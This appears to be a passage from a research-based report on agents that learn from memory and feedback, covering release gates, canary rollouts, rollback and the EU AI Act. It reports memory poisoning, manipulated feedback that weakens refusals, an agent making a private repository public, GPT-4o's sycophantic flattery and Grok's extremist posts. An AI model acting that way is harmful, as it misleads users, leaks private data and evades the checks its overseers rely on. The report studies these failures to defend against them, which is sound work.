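A memory can also make an agent's actions less safe without affecting its refusals. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that remember personal facts about their users. In one scenario, the agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it selects a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

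The researchers built 105 scenarios in which irrelevant preferences might affect professional work, and tested eight models on them. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the critical settings changed to a worse value with neutral memories, compared with 38% to 83% when the memories expressed a preference such as impatience or thrift.

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to maximise the effect on GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the settings they affected. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

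Common memory software didn't prevent the problem. It often stored a preference without its original context, so a remark about novels could become a general instruction to work quickly. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved this.

Real tools have similar weaknesses. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. They then stress-tested 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and induced harmful changes in 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. In one test, an agent made a private repository public even though it held code covered by health privacy law.

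A test that checks only whether the agent picked the right tool would miss these errors. For example, the refund agent could call the payment tool for the right customer but turn off the fraud check because that customer once said they hate waiting.

### When outsiders supply the lessons

A hostile message to a frozen agent affects the conversation it arrives in. If an agent learns from its conversations, the same message may also affect how it treats other people later. The sender doesn't need access to the company's systems, because the agent writes the lesson itself. Web pages and tool outputs can have the same effect. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts agents that learn in this way with systems that only look things up in a fixed store, where an error is confined to a single lookup.

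Feedback gives outsiders a second route, since a customer who makes a false claim can also rate the agent highly for paying it.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, measured what happens when a memory already contains a mixture of correct and misleading entries. The agent handled three related tasks in a row and stored its response after each one. In some tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but inconvenient answers. With Qwen3-235B and this biased feedback, the share of unsafe responses was:

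| | First task | Third task | Third task, with safety prompt | Third task, with safety prompt and correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 76.9% | 83.1% | 53.7% | 26.9% |
| Using tools | 74.7% | 90.4% | 85.5% | 81.7% |

Most of the unsafe behaviour was present from the first task, so it came from the misleading entries the researchers put in the memory. Biased feedback and the agent's own stored responses then made the behaviour worse. A safety prompt and a tool for correcting memories helped a lot when the agent answered questions but little when it used tools, where mistakes can have direct consequences.

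Learning from outsiders doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and edit the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested them on 30 hostile web pages. The share of attacks that succeeded fell for all four models, by 3 to 20 percentage points.

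Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned caution from the site, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. A company can't rely on its customers to teach its agents the same caution.

### The same risk in production logs

Periodic re-tuning also learns from what outsiders have written, because its tasks come from production logs. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested an extreme version of this. They used TextGrad, an offline prompt optimiser, to tune GPT-4.1's prompt for 50 steps on harmful requests alone. They then measured how often the model complied with other harmful requests, recording the highest rate reached at any step:

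| Score used for tuning | Compliance before tuning | Highest compliance during tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Manipulated feedback | 7% | 54% |

When the optimiser used the helpfulness score, it soon wrote safety rules into the prompt, probably because the scoring model had learned to treat harmful answers as unhelpful. The correctness score gave less weight to harm, so the optimiser could raise that score while weakening refusals. The developers' choice of what to measure was enough to make the prompt less safe, without anyone tampering with the score.

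Manipulated feedback did the most damage. For another form of manipulation, marking suspect feedback in customers' messages cut the rise in compliance from 23 points to 7. Real logs contain far fewer harmful requests than this experiment did, and a team would release only one version of the prompt, which might not be the worst.

Re-tuning from logs also leaves time for review before the new prompt reaches anyone. At the refund shop, an engineer could remove suspicious tickets, correct false success labels and read the new prompt. But Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues point out that privacy rules may prevent developers from reading customers' messages. Developers might then see only the overall score, which could rise even as the prompt became less safe.

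### Putting refusals in the gate

Shao and colleagues recommend running automatic safety tests before any self-modified component goes live. The refund shop could store 60 requests that the agent must refuse, such as a request to send one customer's address to another or to pay a refund to a stranger's card. The shop also needs 60 legitimate requests that look similar, such as a customer asking to correct their own address, to catch a version that refuses too much.

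A few tests can detect a collapse like SE-Agent's. If an agent refuses only 54.4% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses ten out of ten is $0.544^{10}$, or about 0.2%. Smaller losses require more tests. To show that the agent complies with less than 5% of harmful requests, the shop needs about 60 tests in which the agent refuses every time.

The gate should treat refusals as a separate condition. If the shop averaged them with ordinary tickets, a draft could make up for lost refusals by deciding more refunds correctly. The search can also use refusals as a limit, as CAPO does with escalations. Comparing each new version with the one the shop originally approved guards against bio-creep here too.

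Safety testing takes many more runs for an agent that learns continuously. If the refund agent stores 40 lessons a day, running all 120 safety requests after each one takes 4,800 runs a day. A shop that re-tunes monthly needs 120 runs for each draft that reaches the gate.

Existing regression tests don't remove the need for this. The memory gate designed by Tang and colleagues checks that a new lesson doesn't make the agent worse at tasks it has already solved, but it can protect a refusal only if the archive contains a case that tests that refusal. The shop's 100 gate tickets are all ordinary refund requests. A draft that decided 80 of them correctly would pass, just as draft A did, even if it gave customers' addresses to anyone who asked.

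## How is a tested change released, watched and undone?

A change that passes its tests can still fail after release. The tests may not have covered some kinds of customer, or the team may release a slightly different version from the one it tested. Teams release changes in stages, keep checking the agent's work and keep an earlier version ready to restore. These precautions limit the damage only if someone notices the fault early, which is difficult when the customer seems satisfied with a wrong decision.

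### One change through Microsoft's cycle

In November 2026, Microsoft published *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide to periodic re-tuning on its platform for building agents. The re-tuning cycle starts on a schedule or when monitoring raises an alert. Suppose the refund shop uses it and gets an alert that scores are falling on orders that came in several parcels.

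The alert comes from evaluators that score live runs. They check whether the available information supports the agent's reply, whether the agent followed its prompt, and whether it picked the right tool and arguments. Other checks look for injected instructions, tool errors and repeated calls that change data, such as paying the same refund twice.

Before anyone edits the prompt, engineers rule out causes other than the prompt. If the payment software is failing, they should repair it, because an optimiser that ran during the outage could write workarounds that would remain in the prompt after the repair. If customers have started making a new kind of request, the agent may first need new tools, rules or tests. Someone may also have changed the judge's prompt or pass mark, which changes the scores even though the agent behaves as before.

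If the prompt seems to be at fault, Foundry samples recent runs into a dataset. It uses MinHash, a quick way of estimating how much two texts overlap, to filter out repetitive messages and select varied conversations. This helps cover unusual cases, but the sample no longer matches the mix of live traffic, so a score on it doesn't estimate how many customers get the right answer. People then review the labels, because what the agent did in a run may not be what it should have done.

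The team also decides in advance whether to aim for higher quality within limits on cost and delay, or for lower cost without letting quality fall below a set minimum. In both cases, a candidate must pass every critical check. The optimiser then searches over instructions, tool descriptions, models and "skills", which are stored procedures the agent can use.

Suppose the search produces draft A, which counts the 30 days from the last parcel. The shop's release software opens a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer can compare line by line with the current version. Draft A must also pass a held-out regression suite; a larger suite can detect smaller losses. The shop then releases the draft to a small share of customers, and if nothing goes wrong, it becomes the baseline for the next cycle.

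Much of this is work for the customer. Microsoft lists four parts that the application team must supply:

| Part | What it means for the refund shop |
|---|---|
| A sandbox for testing tools | A copy of the payment system that sends no money |
| Reviewed outcome labels | The correct decision for each sampled ticket |
| A release policy script | Code that blocks a draft if it fails a required test |
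| Canary routing for sessions | Code that decides which conversations use the new version |

These four parts determine most of the cycle's safety. For example, draft B could get full marks on the standard evaluators, because an agent using draft B is following its instructions when it accepts the date a customer gives, and the payment tool is the right tool for a refund request. The shop would need its own check that compares each payment with the courier's records.

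The optimiser is still a preview product, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)*, from August 2026, advises against using it for production workloads. The overview also states that, for simpler agents whose tools run on the customer's side, the optimiser can rewrite a tool's description but can't evaluate what happens when the agent calls the tool.

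### Releasing the version that passed

A team can release a draft by accident when they save it. On Foundry, every edit to a prompt creates a new version, and by default the platform sends all traffic to the newest one, according to Microsoft's guide to configuring agents. An engineer who saved draft B to test it would immediately release it to customers.

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, therefore tells teams to pin the version that serves customers before creating a candidate. They should record the candidate's exact version number, then test and promote that version. A script that fetches "the latest version" again after the tests might pick up an edit a colleague made in the meantime. Microsoft reports that in its customers' rollouts this requirement was "simple to state and easy to miss".

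A company that runs the agent in several regions has to repeat the check in each. Regions may differ in settings or in available models and tools, so a healthy release in one doesn't prove that the others are serving the version that passed.

### Two loops from OpenAI

The pharmaceutical summariser built by Kwatra and colleagues gives less protection at release. The published code tries up to three prompts on each section of the document. It accepts a prompt if three of the four graders pass it or if the average score reaches 0.85. If all three attempts fail, the newest prompt stays in use for the next section, even if an earlier one scored higher.

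The tutorial's sample log shows the effect of this rule. On the first section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed, while its second rewrite averaged 0.762 and passed because it satisfied more graders. The final prompt averaged 0.802 over three sections. No later version had a higher average than the original, but the loop ran the original on only one section, so the log isn't enough to tell which prompt is better. The tutorial recommends human approval and further safeguards for real use.

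It also includes a rollback function, but when an engineer restores version 2, the code deletes every later version from the history, including the faulty one. The next new prompt becomes version 3 again, so someone investigating the fault could find logs marked "version 3" that refer to two different prompts. A safer design keeps every version and records the rollback as a new event.

The second tutorial, which OpenAI published in May 2026, starts from five recorded runs of a financial analyst agent. Models turn human and automated feedback on those runs into tests. A tool called HALO then ranks possible changes, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can implement them.

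As published, the gate in this loop scores the answers the agent gave before any change, and all five passed. It never runs the edited agent, so it can't reject a bad edit. OpenAI notes that a team must connect a candidate revision to the tests to validate it. A team that skipped this step and let the workflow merge changes automatically would release every edit untested, while the gate still showed five passes out of five.

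### What a version has to include

Restoring an old prompt brings back the old behaviour only if everything else the agent depends on is the same as before. Suppose the shop releases draft A together with a change to its order lookup tool, which used to return one delivery date and now returns a list. If engineers later restore only the prompt, the agent will be told to count from "the delivery date" but will have several dates to choose from, a combination nobody has tested.

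A version should therefore specify the prompt, the model and the tools. It should give the model's exact identifier, because a provider may update the model behind a general name, and a prompt tuned for one model can work less well with another. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also advises teams to track changes to tool permissions, decision boundaries and escalation thresholds. In the refund shop, these would include the largest payment the agent can make without asking a person.

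The evaluator and the graded dataset belong in the record too, because a score can't be interpreted without them, even though they don't affect how the agent treats customers. If version 11 scored 80% with last month's evaluator and version 12 scores 76% with a stricter one, the shop might restore version 11 for no good reason. To compare the two versions fairly, it has to score both with the same evaluator on the same tickets.

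Existing tools record different parts of this. The history kept by Kwatra and colleagues stores the prompt, model, time and evaluation identifiers, but has no dedicated field for tools. Foundry stores each agent version as a snapshot that nobody can edit, but the shop's payment software and order database are updated separately. Microsoft warns that release software, security tools and people using the web portal can all change an agent's settings, so a team has to decide which of them controls each setting.

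### Testing on live requests without answering them

In shadow testing, the new version receives copies of live requests while the current version continues to answer customers. The software records the new version's decisions but discards its replies, so the shop can test the new version without affecting customers.

The new version must not be able to take real actions. It can look up an order, but its payment calls must go to a sandbox, or the shop would pay some refunds twice.

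Shadow testing could reveal draft B's mistakes quickly. Out of every 100 tickets, draft B would wrongly pay ten customers who give false dates and correct four of the agent's other errors, so it would disagree with the current prompt on 14, or 28 a day at 200 tickets a day. A supervisor who checked only those disagreements against the courier's records would find about 20 mistaken payments on the first day, none of which had cost the shop money. This check misses errors that both prompts make, but those errors aren't a reason to prefer the current prompt.

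Shadow testing works less well for conversations. If the current version refuses a refund and draft A would have asked about a second parcel, the customer's next message answers the refusal, so the shadow conversation no longer makes sense. The method also can't show how customers would respond to the new version over time, for example by making more false claims. Running two versions roughly doubles the cost of the agent's model calls.

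### How many customers meet a fault

A canary release exposes only a few customers to the new version at first. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* suggests sending 5% of traffic to it for 24 hours, then 25%, 50% and 100% over several days. AWS suggests starting at 5% to 10%.

If a share $s$ of $N$ daily tickets goes to the new version, and the team takes $d$ days to discover a fault that affects a fraction $q$ of tickets, the number of faulty decisions is about

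$$s \times N \times d \times q.$$

The refund shop has 200 tickets a day, and draft B wrongly pays 10% of them:

| Time until the shop stops draft B | Tickets under a 5% canary | Wrongly paid | Tickets under full release | Wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 days | 30 | 3 | 600 | 60 |
| 14 days | 140 | 14 | 2,800 | 280 |

The canary reduces the harm by a factor of 20 if the share stays at 5% until someone finds the fault. If the shop spends one day each at 5%, 25% and 50% and then releases draft B to everyone, the draft will have handled 2,360 tickets by the fortnightly audit. That is only 16% fewer than under full release, so the stages need to last longer than the feedback takes to arrive.

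Microsoft's sample code for a canary release increases traffic much faster than its written advice recommends. Every four hours, the code tests the new version and adds 20 percentage points of traffic if the result is within 5% of the baseline. A version that starts with 5% of traffic and keeps passing reaches all customers after five checks, in less than a day.

The sample code also uses a stored dataset, not live results, to decide whether to continue at each step, although the guide recommends watching error rates and how often the agent completes its task. A version with a fault that the dataset doesn't test for would therefore pass every check, as it did before release, while the fault affected more customers.

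Foundry's support for splitting traffic also depends on the kind of agent. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agents* gives an example that sends 90% of requests to one version and 10% to another, but Microsoft's general guide to configuring agents states that only one version can receive traffic at a time. A team should confirm that its agent can use a canary before planning a release around one.

### Choosing when to stop

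A threshold on average accuracy works badly for a small canary. Suppose the shop has a person check all ten of the first day's canary tickets, and it rolls back if accuracy is more than 5 points below the usual 74%. Six or fewer correct decisions would trigger a rollback. This rule would stop draft B, which is 68% accurate, about 40% of the time, and it would stop a version no different from the current one about 25% of the time by chance.

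A rule aimed at a particular harm works better. If the shop stops the release as soon as the new version pays a refund that contradicts the courier's records, it has a 65% chance of stopping draft B on the first day ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) and a 96% chance within three days. In this example, the agent refuses those refunds under the current prompt, so the rule wouldn't stop a new version that did the same.

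Such a rule works only for harms that the team has anticipated and can recognise quickly. A single disclosed address or duplicate payment could justify stopping. Slower measures, such as how many customers reopen their tickets, need more data and suit the later stages better.

Even a well-chosen rule can't detect a problem that never comes up. A complication that affects one ticket in 200 will appear about once every 20 days in a canary that handles ten tickets a day. For rare but serious cases, the shop should rely on the regression suite, where it can include as many examples as it likes.

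### Going back

The quickest rollback switches traffic to a version that is still running. In a blue-green release, the company keeps complete copies of the old and new systems and sends all traffic to one of them. Microsoft estimates that switching back takes seconds, compared with hours for reversing a canary. However, the company must run twice the infrastructure during the changeover. Blue-green release also doesn't limit how many customers encounter a fault before traffic is switched back, so Microsoft recommends using it in staging and a canary in production. The company can also use feature flags, settings that turn a new behaviour on or off for particular customers without another release.

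AWS advises automating rollback so that it finishes within five minutes. A person can trigger it, or an alarm can when quality falls below a threshold. AWS also tells teams to label the last version known to work well, which may not be the one before the current version. Suppose the shop releases a faulty version 12 and builds version 13 on top of it before noticing the fault. Going back one version would restore version 12 and keep the fault, so the shop needs to go back to version 11.

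The five minutes run from the decision to roll back until the earlier version is restored, and don't include the days that may pass before anyone notices a problem. Restoring the earlier version also doesn't recover money the agent has paid or withdraw promises it has made. The restored version may refuse a refund on Thursday that the agent promised a customer on Wednesday. If every ticket records which version handled it, staff can find those customers and decide whether to honour the promise.

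The same labels let the shop exclude the faulty version's runs from the next round of tuning, so the optimiser doesn't learn the fault again. According to Microsoft, Foundry lets a team restrict its sample to one known release, so the shop could draw next month's tickets only from version 11. Rollback is harder if the agent also writes its own memories, because the shop may need to undo some entries and keep the rest.

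Microsoft recommends rehearsing recovery, including a check that the restored system can finish authorised work. For the refund shop, a rehearsal might reveal that version 11 can't read tickets whose format changed with version 12. The shop could then fix the problem before it has to roll back an agent that is paying out on false claims.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. The fault became clear only after the update had gone through tests and a limited trial. OpenAI's developers made this change by training the model's weights, not by running an automated prompt loop.

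According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model's offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model. The company later wrote that releasing it was the wrong decision.

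The training had also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Both the ratings and the A/B tests could favour sycophantic answers, because people often like being agreed with. A canary release at the refund shop would have the same problem if it measured customer satisfaction.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was a quick temporary measure, but removing the cause meant replacing the model. OpenAI also decided that behavioural problems can block a release even when A/B test results are good.

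### A few lines of instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. xAI said that month that the behaviour was caused by an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The underlying language model had not changed. The update was active for about 16 hours, and xAI suspended the bot's replies on X while it dealt with the problem.

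To find the cause, xAI removed and varied parts of the instructions and observed the results. It identified several lines as responsible: a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and instructions to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI said that in some conversations these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce the user's extremist views.

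xAI's statement doesn't describe an automated optimiser writing or selecting these lines, so the case isn't evidence about how often prompt-tuning loops cause such failures. It does confirm that a small change to instructions can have severe effects in a public system. The lines about tone and engagement would look like ordinary style advice to a reviewer. A regression suite could have tested them by having the bot reply to hostile and extremist posts, where matching the user's tone is dangerous.

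## What more does an agent need if it keeps changing itself?

An agent that learns in service has no single new version that a team can test, release and later restore. If the refund agent handles 200 tickets and stores 40 lessons a day, each version of its playbook lasts about five tickets. Five tickets are too few to evaluate a version with a canary release, and the agent would be using a different version by the time the team had a result.

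Running several copies of the agent adds another problem. Suppose the shop runs five copies that share one playbook. A bad lesson can then affect every customer within minutes. If each copy learns separately, the lesson affects only about a fifth of the customers, but the shop has five playbooks to check, and two customers with the same complaint may get different answers.

Later lessons can also build on a bad one. Deleting the original then leaves behind whatever the agent concluded from it.

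### Snapshots and origin records

A snapshot is a saved copy of everything the agent has learned up to a given point. Text snapshots take little storage. A playbook of 20,000 tokens is roughly 80 kilobytes, so saving it after each of 40 daily changes would use about 1.2 gigabytes a year. If the agent also looks up past runs, the snapshot has to include them. Each ticket's record should include which snapshot was in use.

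An origin record lists the ticket that prompted an entry, the feedback on that ticket, the model that wrote the entry and any earlier entries that influenced it. That influence is hard to establish. The refund agent reads its whole playbook on every ticket, so a bad entry was in its prompt when it wrote every later one. If the shop treated all those later entries as influenced by the bad one, it would reject sound lessons too. The shop could instead have the agent mark which entries helped it, as ACE's Generator does, and count only those as influences, but a model can be wrong about what it relied on. The record is therefore best used to identify entries that might be bad, which the shop can test by replaying old tickets with and without them.

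### Removing entry 12

Suppose the playbook has 20 entries when a supervisor notices the wrong payments. Entry 12 is draft B, the rule to accept whatever delivery date a customer gives. The agent applied it on a later ticket, received a high rating and stored entry 15, which is advice not to delay a refund to check the courier's records. It then derived entry 19 from entry 15. Entry 19 is a rule to accept the recipient's date for a gift. The other six entries written since entry 12 are sound, and one of them contains draft A's rule about counting from the last parcel.

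The shop replays its 100 labelled gate tickets, of which ten involve a false date, in its payment sandbox. The results might be:

| Playbook | False claims paid, out of 10 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 entries | 10 | 70 |
| Without entry 12 | 8 | 72 |
| Without entries 12, 15 and 19 | 0 | 80 |
| Snapshot from before entry 12 | 0 | 74 |

Removing any one of entries 12, 15 and 19 barely helps, because the other two still lead the agent to believe the customer. A shop that tested entries one at a time could conclude that all three were nearly harmless, so it needs the origin record to know which ones to remove together.

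Full rollback restores the snapshot from before entry 12. It is quick and doesn't require knowing how the entries are related, but it discards six sound lessons and the six correct decisions that came with them. Selective removal keeps those lessons, but it fails if the record omits a descendant. The shop can combine the two by restoring the snapshot immediately and adding back the sound entries once they pass the gate. They need testing because the agent has never served customers with this combination of entries.

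The shop also has to correct the grades on tickets that the agent decided using the bad entries. Otherwise the agent may read those apparent successes and write entry 12 again, which is the "error reproduction" that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe.

### Detecting a harmful memory before the agent acts

Replaying a task for every memory the agent retrieves takes too long while a customer is waiting. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the replays in advance and uses the results to train a small model that scores memories during service.

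To produce the training data, they restore the agent's state just before an action. One copy continues with its memories unchanged. For the other, a language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The researchers then compare the two runs and record whether the rewrite:

- changed the agent's next action
- stopped an attack
- prevented a policy violation
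- allowed a failed task to succeed

They repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote on each outcome. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, then learns to predict the four outcomes from information available before the agent acts. During deployment, it scores each retrieved memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites any memory whose highest predicted probability exceeds a threshold.

In November 2026, DriftGuard caught 55% to 73% of harmful memories on three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless memories. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and some examples, caught 40% to 56%. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were harmful. Out of 1,000 memories, DriftGuard would flag about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. About four in five flags would be false alarms, which is one reason to rewrite flagged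 memories instead of deleting them.

In tests of the complete defence, DriftGuard reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack from between 20% and 77% to between 3% and 6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, and replaying the runs live would have taken roughly 20 times as long.

These tests used memories an attacker had planted, so they don't show how well DriftGuard would detect a mistake the agent had taught itself, such as entry 12. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. Entries 12, 15 and 19 would be difficult for this method because rewriting any one of them leaves two others giving similar advice.

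### Keeping a rule only after measuring it

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, try to stop bad lessons from becoming permanent. Their software scores the agent's work after every turn. If a score stops improving or falls well below its peak, and a further check confirms a failure, the software notifies the agent, which writes a rule to prevent the problem. The agent can't edit the evaluator, the gate or the stored sessions the gate uses.

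The gate replays up to three sessions that had the same failure and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had worked. Let $\Delta_j(s_i)$ be the change in measure $j$ on session $s_i$, where every measure runs from 0 to 1. The agent keeps the rule only if

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(s_i) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for some failed session}, \qquad \Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

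The target is the measure that the rule was meant to improve. A loss of 0.05 on any other measure leads to rejection, however much the target improves.

In September 2026, the researchers ran the system with four models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6, plus Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on app, command-line and customer service tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these, the rule fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A system that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. The gate probably missed other harmful rules, because it replayed at most two protected sessions each time.

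The gain was small. Average task scores were higher with the system in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the larger of those two tests, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers didn't test a version that kept every rule without checking it, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the gate. The system also cost 1.72 times as much to run and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

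A proposed rule is already active while the system tests it, so the refund shop's agent could still use entry 12 to pay the next customer. If replay is impossible, the system only checks whether the original failure recurs in the next three sessions, which can't reveal other damage the rule causes. On the command-line tasks, where the system had to rely on this weaker test, it rejected no rules.

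Rules that pass testing separately can also do harm together. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the learning agent scored 0.017 higher than the ordinary agent in the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 lower in the last. Over the same period, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The system retested the whole set of rules on stored failures, but it looked for a drop of at least 0.05 on a single case, and this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules were competing for the model's attention or contradicting each other.

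### Limits, fixed comparisons and freezing

Limiting how many lessons an agent can store each day slows this build-up and makes errors easier to trace. If a bad entry goes unnoticed for two weeks, an agent storing 40 lessons a day could add 560 more in that time. At three a day, it would add 42, which a person could read in an afternoon. However, the agent would also learn useful things more slowly. Limiting the length of entries is less effective, because a bad entry can be as short as entry 12, which is a single sentence.

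To notice a slow decline, the shop can keep a frozen copy of the agent and run it on the same tickets without sending its replies. If both agents get worse, the customers or the tools have probably changed. If only the learning agent gets worse, its memory is the likely cause. The shop has to score both agents against correct answers, not customer ratings. In the earlier example, detecting a 2-point loss took about 1,170 tickets, or six days if both agents handle every ticket. Running the frozen agent on only 20 tickets a day would extend that to two months.

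When something goes wrong, an automatic freeze stops the agent from learning. The trigger could be a payment that contradicts the courier's records, a failed refusal test, or a clear gap between the learning agent and the frozen one. If the software checks that gap every day, it needs a sequential test that allows for repeated checking. Freezing alone leaves entry 12 in use, so the software should also restore the last approved snapshot.

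*GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) routinely freezes the agent after it learns on one set of tasks, and the agent then handles other tasks with a fixed playbook. This is closer to periodic re-tuning than to continuous learning. The agent has no reference answers to learn from, so before each task a model turns the request and the tool descriptions into a list of yes-or-no checks. Code tests the checks it can, such as whether a command ran without errors, and the model judges the rest.

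GUARD uses these checks to separate new damage from old weaknesses. A check that passed under the previous playbook and fails under the current one gets priority 2, one that failed under both gets priority 1, and one that now passes gets priority 0. The model then writes at least two new playbooks and tests them on the same tasks. The better one replaces the current playbook only if

$$\bar{S}_{\text{new}} - \bar{S}_{\text{old}} > H,$$

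where $\bar{S}$ is the average score and $H$ is the total loss on tasks that got worse, divided by the number of tasks. The left side equals the gains minus the losses, so the gains must be more than twice the losses. Draft A would pass, with eight fixes and two regressions. If a few regressions are the only obstacle, GUARD can add a condition that narrows the new rule and test it again.

In November 2026, GUARD was tested with Gemini 4 on four sequences of tasks that changed type without warning. GUARD's frozen agents averaged 73.2% at the end, compared with 72.4% for GEPA and 69.9% for an agent that never learned. The lead over GEPA amounts to about three tasks out of 360. GUARD's more distinctive result is that its average never fell after any of the 12 blocks of learning, while the averages of the other learning methods fell after three to eight of them.

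On 43 calendar tasks, GUARD scored 80.8% and the agent without learning scored 71.9%. The 80.8% came from the last of five GUARD configurations that the researchers tried on the same test tasks, so the average of the five, 77.1%, is a fairer estimate. All five beat the best rival, which scored 74.5%.

A further experiment tested GUARD with and without its gate. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its work and wrote the playbooks. Average accuracy across five kinds of office work was 65.8% without learning, 66.5% with GUARD and 56.1% with GUARD's gate removed, so in this test the gate mainly prevented harm.

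Zhang and colleagues prove that the score can't fall on the tasks the gate uses, but that score comes from GUARD's own reviewer. If the reviewer judged refunds by how pleased the customer was, it would score draft B as 14 gains and no losses. The gate would accept the draft, and freezing the playbook would then preserve the mistake until the next round of learning.

### What rollback cannot reverse

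Restoring an old memory changes only what the agent does next. If entry 12 had been in use for a fortnight, the shop would still have to ask customers to return about 280 payments. It also couldn't take back a message that a customer had already read, or someone's address if the agent had sent it to a stranger.

The agent's actions also leave records in other systems. A wrongly refunded order may appear in the accounts as a valid return, and in the stock database as a jacket on its way back to the warehouse. The restored agent will treat those records as correct. Staff have to fix each one, and they can start by using the ticket records to see which snapshot handled each ticket.

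Tayebati and colleagues warn that their gate can't rule out failures from irreversible actions, so the shop needs a safeguard that works before the agent acts. It could delay any payment that depended on a lesson less than a day old and test new lessons overnight. If a lesson failed, the shop would cancel the payments before any money left. Some customers would wait a day longer for a refund even when the lesson passed. Messages are harder to delay in a live conversation, so a person should first approve any new lesson that affects what the agent may promise or disclose.

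### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions for systems that keep learning, but both apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An ordinary refund agent probably belongs to neither group.

Article 15(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also have measures to deal with any such feedback loops. A hiring agent, for example, might create a loop by learning from records of who got hired after it had helped choose the shortlist. The provision allows learning in service and doesn't prescribe a particular gate or rollback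 method.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. For systems that continue to learn, the full text of *Article 43* doesn't count a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

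The exception suits online adaptation within known bounds. A provider could describe in advance the changes in an agent that chooses among 12 tested instructions, as ALSO does. This would be much harder for an agent that can write unrestricted lessons. An agent tuned offline doesn't need the exception while it stays frozen. If developers re-tune it periodically, the provider has to consider whether each release is a substantial modification, and it is less clear that the developers' updates count as the system continuing to learn.

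Neither provision is in effect for high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It left both paragraphs unchanged, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but it postponed the high-risk requirements. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The technical standards that would help companies comply are also late. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

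The amendment also narrows which products Articles 15 and 43 cover. It moves machinery to a part of Annex I where they don't apply directly, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. For some other products, the Commission may limit the duties in Article 15 if existing safety law already gives the same protection.

Systems on the market before these dates can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The amendment's introductory text doesn't specify whether an agent that rewrites its own playbook has changed its design, so a provider that relies on this grace period takes a legal risk by letting the agent keep learning.

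### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

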